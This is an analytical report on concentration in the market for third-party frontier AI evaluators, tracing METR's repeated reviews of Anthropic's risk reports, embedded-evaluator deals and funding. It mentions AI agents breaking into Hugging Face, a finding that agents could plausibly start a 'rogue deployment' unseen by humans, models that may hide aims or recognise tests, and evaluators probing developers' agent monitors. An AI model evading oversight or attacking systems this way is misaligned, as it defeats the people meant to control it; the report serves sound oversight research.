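# Market concentration among third-party AI evaluators, and whether repeated audits entrench one of them

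## What do third-party AI evaluators do, and what would entrenchment mean?

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside an AI developer that tests the developer's systems or reviews its claims about their safety. The relevant developers here are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the best current performance. These companies test their own models for safety, but they also want to release them, and an outsider may think of a test that the company's staff did not. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or help with biological weapons. Others look for misbehaviour, such as lying, or examine the company's safety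 procedures. A developer can respond by adding safeguards, disclosing the problem or delaying the release.

Only a few third-party organisations evaluate frontier AI models, and several of them work with the same developers repeatedly. An evaluator that already works with a developer is the incumbent there. The worry is that incumbents become hard to replace for reasons largely unrelated to how well they test.

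### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is one agreed piece of evaluation work for or with one developer. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit) documented one of its engagements unusually well. In spring 2026, it reviewed the part of a risk report in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development.

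*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually grant evaluators access to non-public material through bespoke agreements whose terms the public rarely sees. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is a partial exception, since it reprints excerpts from the company's contracts. Evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement and need OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, so it also covers evaluators' own test results on those models. OpenAI offers all its evaluators compensation, in money or subsidised use of its models, that never depends on their findings, though some decline it.

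The next step is getting access. To test a model, an evaluator may get an early version, sometimes with the safeguards removed, and sometimes a view of the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR needed documents instead. According to the appendix, Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public supplement on 6 March, which included an internal review of the report and the questions from a staff survey. The team could discuss the material with Anthropic employees in a shared chat channel.

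METR spent the next weeks reviewing Anthropic's argument, which rested mainly on that survey. The survey asked 16 employees whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR objected that a respondent who chose it might have meant anything from 0% to 50%, which is a wide range for supporting a claim of very low risk. It also found that one respondent had never answered the question directly, although Anthropic's report said that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold.

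METR sent Anthropic an itemised list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft of the whole review on 14 April. At this stage a developer can correct mistakes and ask for redactions. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR accepted this because the process was still a pilot, but said it wanted to drop the veto in future. Anthropic made no redactions and did not use the veto.

In May METR (2026) published together two versions of its review of Anthropic's risk report. The original covers the report as METR received it. The updated version accounts for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make and leaves out a complaint about a miscounted answer. In both, METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence did not show it.

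Publishing both versions fixes a weakness in the procedure, because a reader who sees only the last draft cannot tell whether the developer answered a missing criticism or the evaluator dropped it under pressure. METR's first review of this type, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier draft, and 3 significant and 9 minor ones in the final text. METR explains that Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the meantime.

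### Four kinds of evaluation

When most people think of third-party AI evaluation, they think of capability testing. For the release of GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long unsupervised tasks, deception, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. The evaluator brings its own tasks and mainly needs access to the model. METR, for example, estimated GPT-5's "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take humans. METR applies the same measure to rival developers' models.

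Reviewers of a developer's own risk report, such as METR, check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, calls this confirmation. It distinguishes confirmation from "robustness" work, in which outsiders apply their own methods, and from supplementation, in which they lend expertise or staff that the developer lacks. A Redwood Research staff member who posts on LessWrong as Buck describes confirmation as analysing evidence and robustness work as generating facts. Buck thinks the two probably take different skills, and that it isn't obvious one organisation should do both.

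METR does both, and the Opus 4.6 review gives some reason to think the combination helps. Anthropic's evidence alone did not persuade METR. Outside evidence, including METR's own evaluations of the model, was decisive. But METR publishes its time-horizon estimates, so a different reviewer could have used them just as well.

An incident investigation begins after something has gone wrong, so nobody can schedule it in advance, and the developer holds the logs that the investigator needs. In summer 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions an outside investigation that followed. OpenAI has since listed critical misalignment incidents as one of four subjects for outside assessment, along with safety cases, safeguards and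 capabilities, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*.

Embedded evaluators differ from other evaluators more in their access than in what they evaluate. They work inside the developer, where they may test models, check claims or investigate incidents. Their access is close to an employee's, though how close varies a good deal. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models, agreed in November 2026 to put six people inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo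 may say so.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's four embedded assessors can read the company's internal chat and that only two seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

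### Who the evaluators are

Most of the best-known evaluators are nonprofits, and METR is the standard example. Goodfire is a commercial evaluator with its own platform for analysing what goes on inside a model. It is also one of the four organisations embedded at OpenAI, where its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Some evaluators are government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit it and its US counterpart with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Consultancies have entered the field more recently. Faculty, owned by Accenture, is working with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

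These organisations have different sources of funding and are accountable to different people, so losing one developer's goodwill would hurt some of them far more than others.

### From pilots to pledges

The work began informally. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR later split off. The testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and had no access to the version that OpenAI released. METR and its predecessor ran similar pilots with Anthropic.

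In 2024, METR publicly corrected the many people who had mistaken these pilots for oversight. It said that nobody should describe it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. Non-disclosure agreements covered everything, METR had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and no one had formally promised that its findings would affect a release. It had also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. METR said that its priority was the science of evaluation, that others could use its methods, and that it would welcome other evaluators to the field.

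The correction is a good reason to use "audit" narrowly. Here it means an evaluation that checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, with access to non-public information. Much of what third-party evaluators do, including most capability testing, does not meet this definition.

Governments also began testing models. In November 2024 the US and UK institutes reported their first joint pre-release test, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 36% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, and that testers could prompt it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

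The Hugging Face attack then turned third-party evaluation from a specialist activity into a public demand. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to embedded evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access. He named METR as an example and cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent. Bank supervisors have similar access, but they answer to the state, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own evaluators. Reuters found experts uneasy about this arrangement.

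Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the company would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Within days, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking every frontier developer to, among other things, embed several evaluators, leave them editorial control and protect them from retaliation. Late in the month, executives of six companies signed a White House document containing a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Apollo Research welcomed the pledges in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators got too little access or money, or if developers ignored the findings. By November, Amodei was proposing in *We Must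 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) to write embedded evaluators into law.

### Three claims that people run together

Discussion of this market tends to conflate three claims. The first is that few evaluators exist. The Frontier Model Forum said so in 2025, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* still reported only a handful of small groups in October 2026. This claim is about concentration, the degree to which a few evaluators do most of the work in a market. The second is that the same evaluator returns to the same developer, as METR has to Anthropic. The third is that returning itself gives the evaluator an advantage over rivals. Evidence for the first two is easy to find, but it does not establish the third.

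Suppose a developer releases a model every six months and wants an outsider to test whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Only three organisations, A, B and C, employ people who can do this. The developer has hired A five times in a row. After each round, it puts the documentation, tool settings and past results in a folder and shares it with all three before choosing again, so B or C could start work within two days. A keeps winning because it has the best virologists. Before the sixth release, those virologists leave for B, and the developer hires B.

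In this case the market is tiny and the developer has used the same evaluator repeatedly, but A's earlier rounds gave it no advantage in the next one. Without the folder, B would have to spend ten weeks learning what A already knows. Those weeks are B's start-up cost, and the developer would also have a switching cost in the staff time needed to help B. With a release due every six months, the developer might well stay with A even after the virologists have left.

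An evaluator is entrenched when it keeps the work because it is the incumbent, even if a rival would do it as well or better once started. The comparison should allow the rival time to get started, since almost any newcomer will look worse in its first month. If A's familiarity with the developer lets it find problems that B would still miss after those ten weeks, then A keeps the job on merit, and its advantage from returning is not entrenchment.

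### What would show entrenchment

A long run of repeat engagements proves little, because a very good evaluator would have one too.

Capable rivals that never get the work would be stronger evidence of entrenchment. Showing this would require a rival with a good record on comparable work, perhaps for another developer, and evidence that the developer turned it down or never asked. Past work is often public, but outsiders almost never learn about refusals, because developers negotiate in private and only the final choice becomes known. One would also have to rule out innocent explanations, such as a rival that had no staff free that month or could not meet the developer's security requirements.

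Entrenchment should also leave someone worse off. Customers of an entrenched supplier usually pay more or wait longer. Price is a poor measure for AI evaluators, because some take no payment and because the public relies on the results as well as the developer who signs the contract. The public benefits when an evaluator examines more and can report more freely. A developer might be content with an incumbent that examined less and reported less freely.

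The little evidence on this point runs in the other direction. In April 2026, Anthropic could veto METR's review. By October, when METR had a team embedded at Anthropic, the company could no longer veto METR's findings and could only require narrowly defined redactions. Public pressure rose sharply between those dates, so repetition may not have contributed to the change. Reuters reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit whose partnership with Anthropic was at an earlier stage, still needed approval to publish. If longer-established evaluators get better terms, the public benefits from their freedom to publish, but newcomers find it harder to prove themselves in public.

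Finally, an entrenched incumbent should be able to keep its position despite poor work. Suppose an evaluator passes a model, another group then finds a serious fault that the evaluator had the access to find, and the developer reappoints the evaluator without asking for any change. The developer must then be keeping the evaluator for some reason other than quality. A single miss might be bad luck, since researchers told NPR that test results often fail to predict how a model behaves outside the test. Showing entrenchment would therefore require a pattern of misses and a standard to judge them by, which several evaluators working on the same claim would provide. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks developers to let embedded evaluators make their disagreements known, which would give outsiders a way to tell whether an evaluator was weak or just unlucky.

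## How concentrated is frontier AI evaluation?

The concentration of frontier AI evaluation can be measured by counting evaluations. Comparing revenues, which would work in most markets, doesn't work here because evaluators do some of the work unpaid. METR, one of the busiest evaluators, accepts free use of AI companies' models but no money from them, so a ranking by fees would put it at zero. The natural place to find evaluations to count is the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and risks.

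### What system cards show

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines 75 public system cards for frontier models and traces each evaluation they cite to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving roughly 166 external ones, or a little over two per system card. The same outside evaluators recurred across developers, and some received funding from developers they helped to evaluate.

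The same small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources repeatedly funded the evaluators. A random draw from a short list of funders would also repeat some names, so the researchers compared the actual pattern with chance allocation and found it significantly more concentrated. Two evaluators that look like rivals may therefore depend on the same foundation, and both could shrink if it lost interest in the subject.

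METR appears to have a broad range of supporters, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and many individuals. However, its list gives no amounts, so one or two donors could still provide most of the money. The ICML finding also concerns funders that recur across the whole field, so a varied list for one evaluator doesn't contradict it. The UK AI Security Institute, itself an evaluator, also helps to fund METR, so the two may not be fully separate sources of scrutiny.

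A more basic weakness of system cards is that developers write them and decide whom to name. Brundage and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind frequently mentions third-party assessment without naming the assessors. The market is more concentrated than the cards suggest if these assessors are the usual few organisations, and less concentrated if they are firms not known for AI safety work. Anonymity may also make the market harder to enter, because other developers can't approach an evaluator they have never heard of.

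It also isn't always clear whether an evaluation is internal or external, since an outsider may write a test that the developer runs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the nonprofit's effort to grade AI companies on safety, lists the biology tests in an Anthropic system card. SecureBio supplied tests of virology, creative biology and ways around the screening of DNA orders. The research organisation FutureHouse supplied another set, and Faculty contributed computational biology tasks. The 68% figure depends partly on how the researchers classified such cases.

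A count also gives a two-day test the same weight as a two-month one, and much of the longest work never appears in a system card. METR's *Updates* page lists ten pieces of work between late October 2025 and early November 2026 that each cover a single developer, seven on Anthropic and three on OpenAI. Only two of the ten are pre-release model tests, which system cards usually report. The others are reviews of risk reports and methods, or attempts to get past the systems developers use to monitor their own AI agents.

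For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR also used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them, according to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. No other evaluator is known to have had comparable access to four rivals at once. System cards therefore probably understate METR's share of the work that needs non-public access.

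### Putting a number on it

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100 squared, or 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero.

Suppose that five evaluators carry out 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10% of all third-party evaluations. These shares are invented. The index is then:

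40² + 25² + 15² + 10² + 10² = 1,600 + 625 + 225 + 100 + 100 = 2,650

Squaring gives large shares extra weight, so the biggest evaluator does 40% of the work but accounts for 60% of the index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized evaluators that would produce the same value. Here that number is about 3.8, so these five evaluators are roughly as concentrated as four equal-sized ones.

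Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Five evaluators with equal shares would score 2,000, and unequal shares would raise the score, so any field of five would count as highly concentrated. But the guidelines are meant for judging mergers, and a high score is not evidence of entrenchment.

The result also depends on how one defines the market. If all five evaluators test for every kind of risk, and each evaluator's share is the same across risks, a developer unhappy with its biology evaluator can switch to any of the other four. If the evaluators instead specialise completely, with one doing all the work on deception (40% of evaluations), another all the work on hacking (25%), and so on, that developer has no alternative. The overall index is 2,650 in both cases, but in the second the index for each risk is 10,000.

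### Who covers which risk

The real field lies between these two cases. Brundage and colleagues describe how evaluators often specialise in a subject or method. Apollo Research concentrates on deception, SecureBio on biological risks, and Irregular on hacking. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, emphasises "white-box" evaluation, which examines a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

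In an earlier edition of its indicator, from July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found a developer whose only reported tests for deception and scheming came from Apollo Research. Without Apollo, that developer's system card might have had nothing on the subject.

The table shows who is publicly known to work on each subject. It draws on Brundage and colleagues, the Future of Life Institute, ITPro and the engagements described earlier.

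| Subject | Third-party evaluators |
|---|---|
| Deception and working against developers | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce |
| Long unsupervised tasks | METR |
| Monitoring of a developer's own agents | METR, with Redwood Research at OpenAI |
| Biological risks | SecureBio, Faculty, Deloitte, Signature Science |
| Hacking | Irregular, UK and US government institutes |
| Resistance to users who try to get around safeguards | FAR.AI, Gray Swan, Haize Labs, UK and US government institutes |
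| Safety culture inside the company | None known in January 2026 |

Biology has the most private suppliers of any dangerous capability listed here, but they aren't interchangeable. A developer that lost access to SecureBio's virology test could not replace it with Faculty's computational tasks, so counting the names in a row overstates how much choice a developer has. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit third-party assessment of safety culture at any frontier developer, and of no third-party testing of Chinese models before release.

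Deception has become the best-covered subject, largely because of the agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will look for subversion and assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will run two assessments, on alignment and on monitoring, around OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train.

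These assignments overlap enough that OpenAI could probably replace one of the four organisations without abandoning the subject. As ITPro describes them, none centres on biology or hacking. OpenAI says it wants an ecosystem with diverse expertise, and using four organisations adds some diversity, though mostly within a single family of risks.

The government institutes are broader, and the British one is large for the field. Brundage and colleagues put the nonprofits METR and Apollo at roughly 21 to 50 and 15 to 20 staff, while the UK institute reported over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had substantially fewer resources. A developer can't hire either institute in place of a private evaluator, because governments set their own priorities and often choose risks that match their security expertise.

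Governments also draw on private evaluators. METR has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI, to support its methods for assessing loss of control. The contract provides only a small part of METR's income, but it gives METR some influence over how a regulator will assess the risk METR specialises in. The office draws on other groups for work on manipulation. Founders Pledge, which directs philanthropic money, has funded FAR.AI to develop evaluations for the office's consortium on the subject and gave Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month task force.

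Most of this expertise is in the United States and the United Kingdom. When evaluators set up the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, all eight founding members were in one of these two countries. They included METR, SecureBio, Transluce and the research institute RAND.

### Why there are so few

Third-party scrutiny of AI is scarce where it requires both specialist knowledge of frontier AI and access to non-public systems. For bias, harmful content and unequal performance, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami et al., 2025) found that outsiders' evaluations were broader and more rigorous than developers' own. Researchers can study many of these problems in publicly available products. Companies can also choose among many conventional security auditors, who check passwords, networks and procedures against long-established standards.

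Few people have the knowledge to evaluate frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised evaluation organisations employed only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. Developers employ thousands and have raised tens of billions of dollars, so they can outbid a nonprofit for almost anyone. Even major jobs can go to very small teams. According to CNBC, two METR employees and a contractor carried out the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

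Embedding uses more of this capacity than ordinary testing does. The team of six at OpenAI would be at least 30% of Apollo's staff on the January estimate. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House pledge in September, according to NPR. If each company took one team of that size for one assessment on one subject, the teams would need 36 people, about twice as many as Apollo had in January.

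Demand is also uneven. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers sometimes use third parties to add capacity during periods of intensive testing, which tend to fall just before a release. Evaluators then rarely get more than a few weeks, and often get only days. An organisation that hired enough people for the busiest week would also have to pay them through the quiet ones, which is easier for a consultancy with other clients than for a small nonprofit.

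Evaluators must also keep developers' secrets secure, and their access makes them a target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its API keys, a code that lets software use a model. Later that year, attackers systematically probed its public-facing systems. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident. It reached this conclusion after a thorough investigation with security consultants, which a newcomer with five employees would struggle to pay for.

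A developer can spare an evaluator the work of building a secure environment. In the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI provides the devices, workspace and computing power. But OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A group whose researchers have never handled confidential material may find this screening harder to pass.

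The research itself is also expensive. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work (capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring). That is in addition to model access, which developers give METR for free. A newcomer without such an arrangement would have to pay for access, and would need money before it had any results to show a donor.

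Evaluators have more work than they can do, so they choose which systems to assess. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators consider how risky a system is and how much they would learn from assessing it, for instance because the developer is offering a new type of access. These criteria are sensible, but they tend to lead evaluators back to the developers that are already the most open. When the paper appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI engaged with them less consistently.

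The buyers are thus concentrated too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on evaluators that a public authority would license, notes that evaluation now happens mainly when a frontier company opts in or asks for it. If two developers account for most requests, an evaluator that neither of them hires has little other work of this kind. This could keep the number of evaluators low even if staff and money were plentiful.

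### New money and new entrants

Funding has become less of a constraint for the best-known evaluators. CNBC reports that METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024. The commitments are nearly five times what METR had sought for its three main lines of work in 2026. These figures are not quite comparable, since donors may spread commitments over several years. METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October, so its hiring had not yet kept pace with its funding.

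If most new money goes to METR, the field will grow and become more concentrated at the same time. That isn't necessarily bad, because a larger METR could take on developers that currently get little outside scrutiny, and nobody has shown that five evaluators with ten staff each would find more than one with fifty. But a larger METR wouldn't give developers or the public an alternative if its work declined.

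Vals AI is the clearest example of growth among evaluators that aren't nonprofits. It was founded in 2024 and builds tests of how well models do professional work in fields such as law, finance and software. CNBC reports that it grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Inc. Russia reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round and that Vals's revenue was eight times that of 2025. Vals keeps its test questions secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers.

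Developers pay Vals to test their models, which gives it income that METR refuses and perhaps a faster way to grow. Vals also tests for cybersecurity and biosecurity and has started a programme for US federal agencies, so it could compete with the safety specialists. For now, it mainly measures whether models are useful, and its expansion would do little for a developer that wants someone to investigate deception inside its training runs.

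In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would embed employees of Accenture's Faculty to test safeguards and assess whether models act in line with human values. Anthropic pays for the work. Accenture has far more staff and corporate clients than any specialist evaluator, but it acquired an existing relationship with Anthropic when it bought Faculty, which had already supplied the computational biology tasks that the Future of Life Institute listed in 2025.

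OpenAI's choice of embedded assessors partly follows a similar pattern. METR's relationship with the company goes back to the testing of GPT-4. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's assignment as building on earlier joint work with OpenAI, including stress tests of training meant to prevent scheming. Both organisations are also obvious choices on merit.

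Transluce has the shortest placement whose length is public. Its staff start in early December 2026 and have six weeks, unpaid, to assess OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. By then, Transluce's team will have read OpenAI's non-public evaluations and many transcripts from earlier training and testing, which a rival starting in 2027 would see for the first time.

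## What does an evaluator learn from repeated work with one developer?

Transluce will finish its work with OpenAI knowing things that a rival doesn't, but this head start matters only if Transluce can use that knowledge again and it still holds for the next model. METR's work with Anthropic is the best-documented case for testing this, with five published reviews of the company's risk reports in just over a year. An evaluator gains two kinds of knowledge from such repeated work. Developer-specific knowledge concerns one developer's models, tools, documents and staff, and is of little use elsewhere. Portable knowledge consists of methods, tasks and skills that an evaluator can use with any developer. A rival can acquire portable knowledge by working with another developer, so an incumbent's advantage would have to come mainly from developer-specific knowledge.

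### The sabotage reviews of October 2025 and March 2026

METR's first review dealt with sabotage, the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted draft of its risk report, an internal team's draft review, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence it had used to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that the models might have learned to pursue bad aims without stating them in their written reasoning, so Anthropic's tests could miss them.

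Perhaps the most useful thing METR brought to this review was an "assurance checklist" from its work with OpenAI. METR had introduced it that summer in its evaluation of GPT-5, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The checklist sets out assumptions for the developer to confirm, for instance that it has not trained a model to make its reasoning look harmless. Anthropic first answered that any training pressure on the reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR has published the checklist, so a rival that had never worked with Anthropic could have asked the same question.

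METR's second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared five passages that it had cut from the public version of its report, another draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible. It doubted that Anthropic's behavioural tests would catch a model that recognised them as tests, and thought the company had little evidence on the upper limit of the model's abilities.

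Two of METR's objections reflect its experience. One was that the new report left out an assumption Anthropic had relied on in its 2025 report, that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. METR asked Anthropic to restore it, though anyone who read both public reports could have noticed the omission.

The other objection would have been harder for a newcomer to raise. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the older model's record to be reassuring. METR disagreed, partly because Anthropic had told it privately how the training had changed, and partly because of its own very uncertain measurements, some from tests still in development.

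Before publication, METR reworded one point to reveal less about those training changes. This was the only redaction from Anthropic's publication check, and METR said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing detail. But as a result, readers learned least about how successive models compare, which is where a returning reviewer has the clearest advantage.

### The May 2026 review

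METR began its third review on 6 March, two days after giving Anthropic the second to check. It was again reviewing Opus 4.6, but this time it examined whether the model could automate research and development. METR already had much of the evidence. Besides the new supplement, it used three things from the sabotage review: the five unpublished passages, the draft internal review and the answers to its questions.

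Anthropic's argument also relied on non-public evidence, some of which METR had received through unnamed "other collaborations". At least two collaborations were under way around that time. One was a three-week test of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. The other was the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic and three of its rivals.

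METR also had its own time horizon estimates for Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6, none of them made specifically for this review. It had early results for Opus 4.6 from a newer test called MirrorCode.

One of METR's criticisms shows how a second review can correct the first. Anthropic's case rested on a survey of 16 employees, which METR had already objected to in March. Three respondents had first said that the model would probably match an entry-level researcher within three months, and two had said that it already could. Anthropic then contacted all five. In March, METR worried that this put pressure on them, but it accepted and repeated the claim that all five had changed their answers. By May, it had learned more about the follow-up and found that one of the five had never answered directly.

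METR had now seen the survey questions as well. The title referred to a specific danger level, and the opening line described the survey as a main input for ruling that level in or out. The key table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording might lead staff to understate what the model could do. It was also sceptical because its own randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people judge such effects accurately. METR's knowledge of the wording was specific to this developer, but the lesson from its trials would apply to a staff survey at any company.

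Anthropic's report alone did not persuade METR. Information that Anthropic shared in correspondence, including examples of the model's mistakes, made METR think the risk was lower, but not by enough to persuade it. METR also needed its own evaluations and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. The private documents therefore helped METR a lot in criticizing the argument, but less in reaching its verdict.

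METR's familiarity with Anthropic did not make up for gaps in its expertise. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields because it assumed models would automate AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but did not investigate it deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and hacking. A biosecurity group working with Anthropic for the first time would have been better placed to do so.

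Anthropic had a general right to veto publication but did not use it. The company had weakened that right by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, because outsiders would have noticed if no review had appeared.

The dates of METR's reviews don't show that familiarity made them much faster. The first took about ten weeks from its official start to publication. The second took three weeks to reach Anthropic's publication check. The third took more than seven weeks, even though it covered one section of a report on a model METR had just examined. The reviews differed in scope, and METR may have staffed them differently, so the dates are weak evidence either way.

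### Two reviews of the August 2026 risk report

In autumn 2026, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report under very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could again veto publication or redact any part, and again did neither. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote in summary that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

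The review published on 5 November went much deeper. It was part of an assessment, from 12 August to 29 October, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR received data on training, computing power and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

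In May, METR complained that Anthropic considered only the full automation of research. It argued that AI might greatly speed up progress while humans still chose the direction. In the autumn it built on this argument by estimating the speed-up directly, and found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said that AI made them around 12 times as productive. METR's scepticism from its earlier trials was still useful, although the models and the questions had changed.

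This time Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster.

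The redactions also keep other evaluators from learning everything METR learned. They can read METR's published criticisms and borrow its methods, but they can't study the best evidence without their own relationship with Anthropic.

METR still did not fully understand Anthropic after a year of earlier work with the company. Its view of what might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times during the assessment, and it said it was not confident in its conclusion on that point. An incumbent evaluator may know which questions to ask but still have to work out most of the answers again in each new assessment.

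The two reviews appeared sixteen days apart and concerned the same document, but one team had only the report while the other had eleven weeks of data and interviews. METR's access depended on what the two organisations had agreed for each piece of work, and did not grow steadily with each engagement.

### The six METR staff at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. Reuters reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to the announcement, quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff can share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The six have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

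If Anthropic requires a redaction, METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. As of 5 November, METR's list of publications contained no findings from the embedded team. McCandlish said that the assessment published that day had begun well before the embedding and was separate from it.

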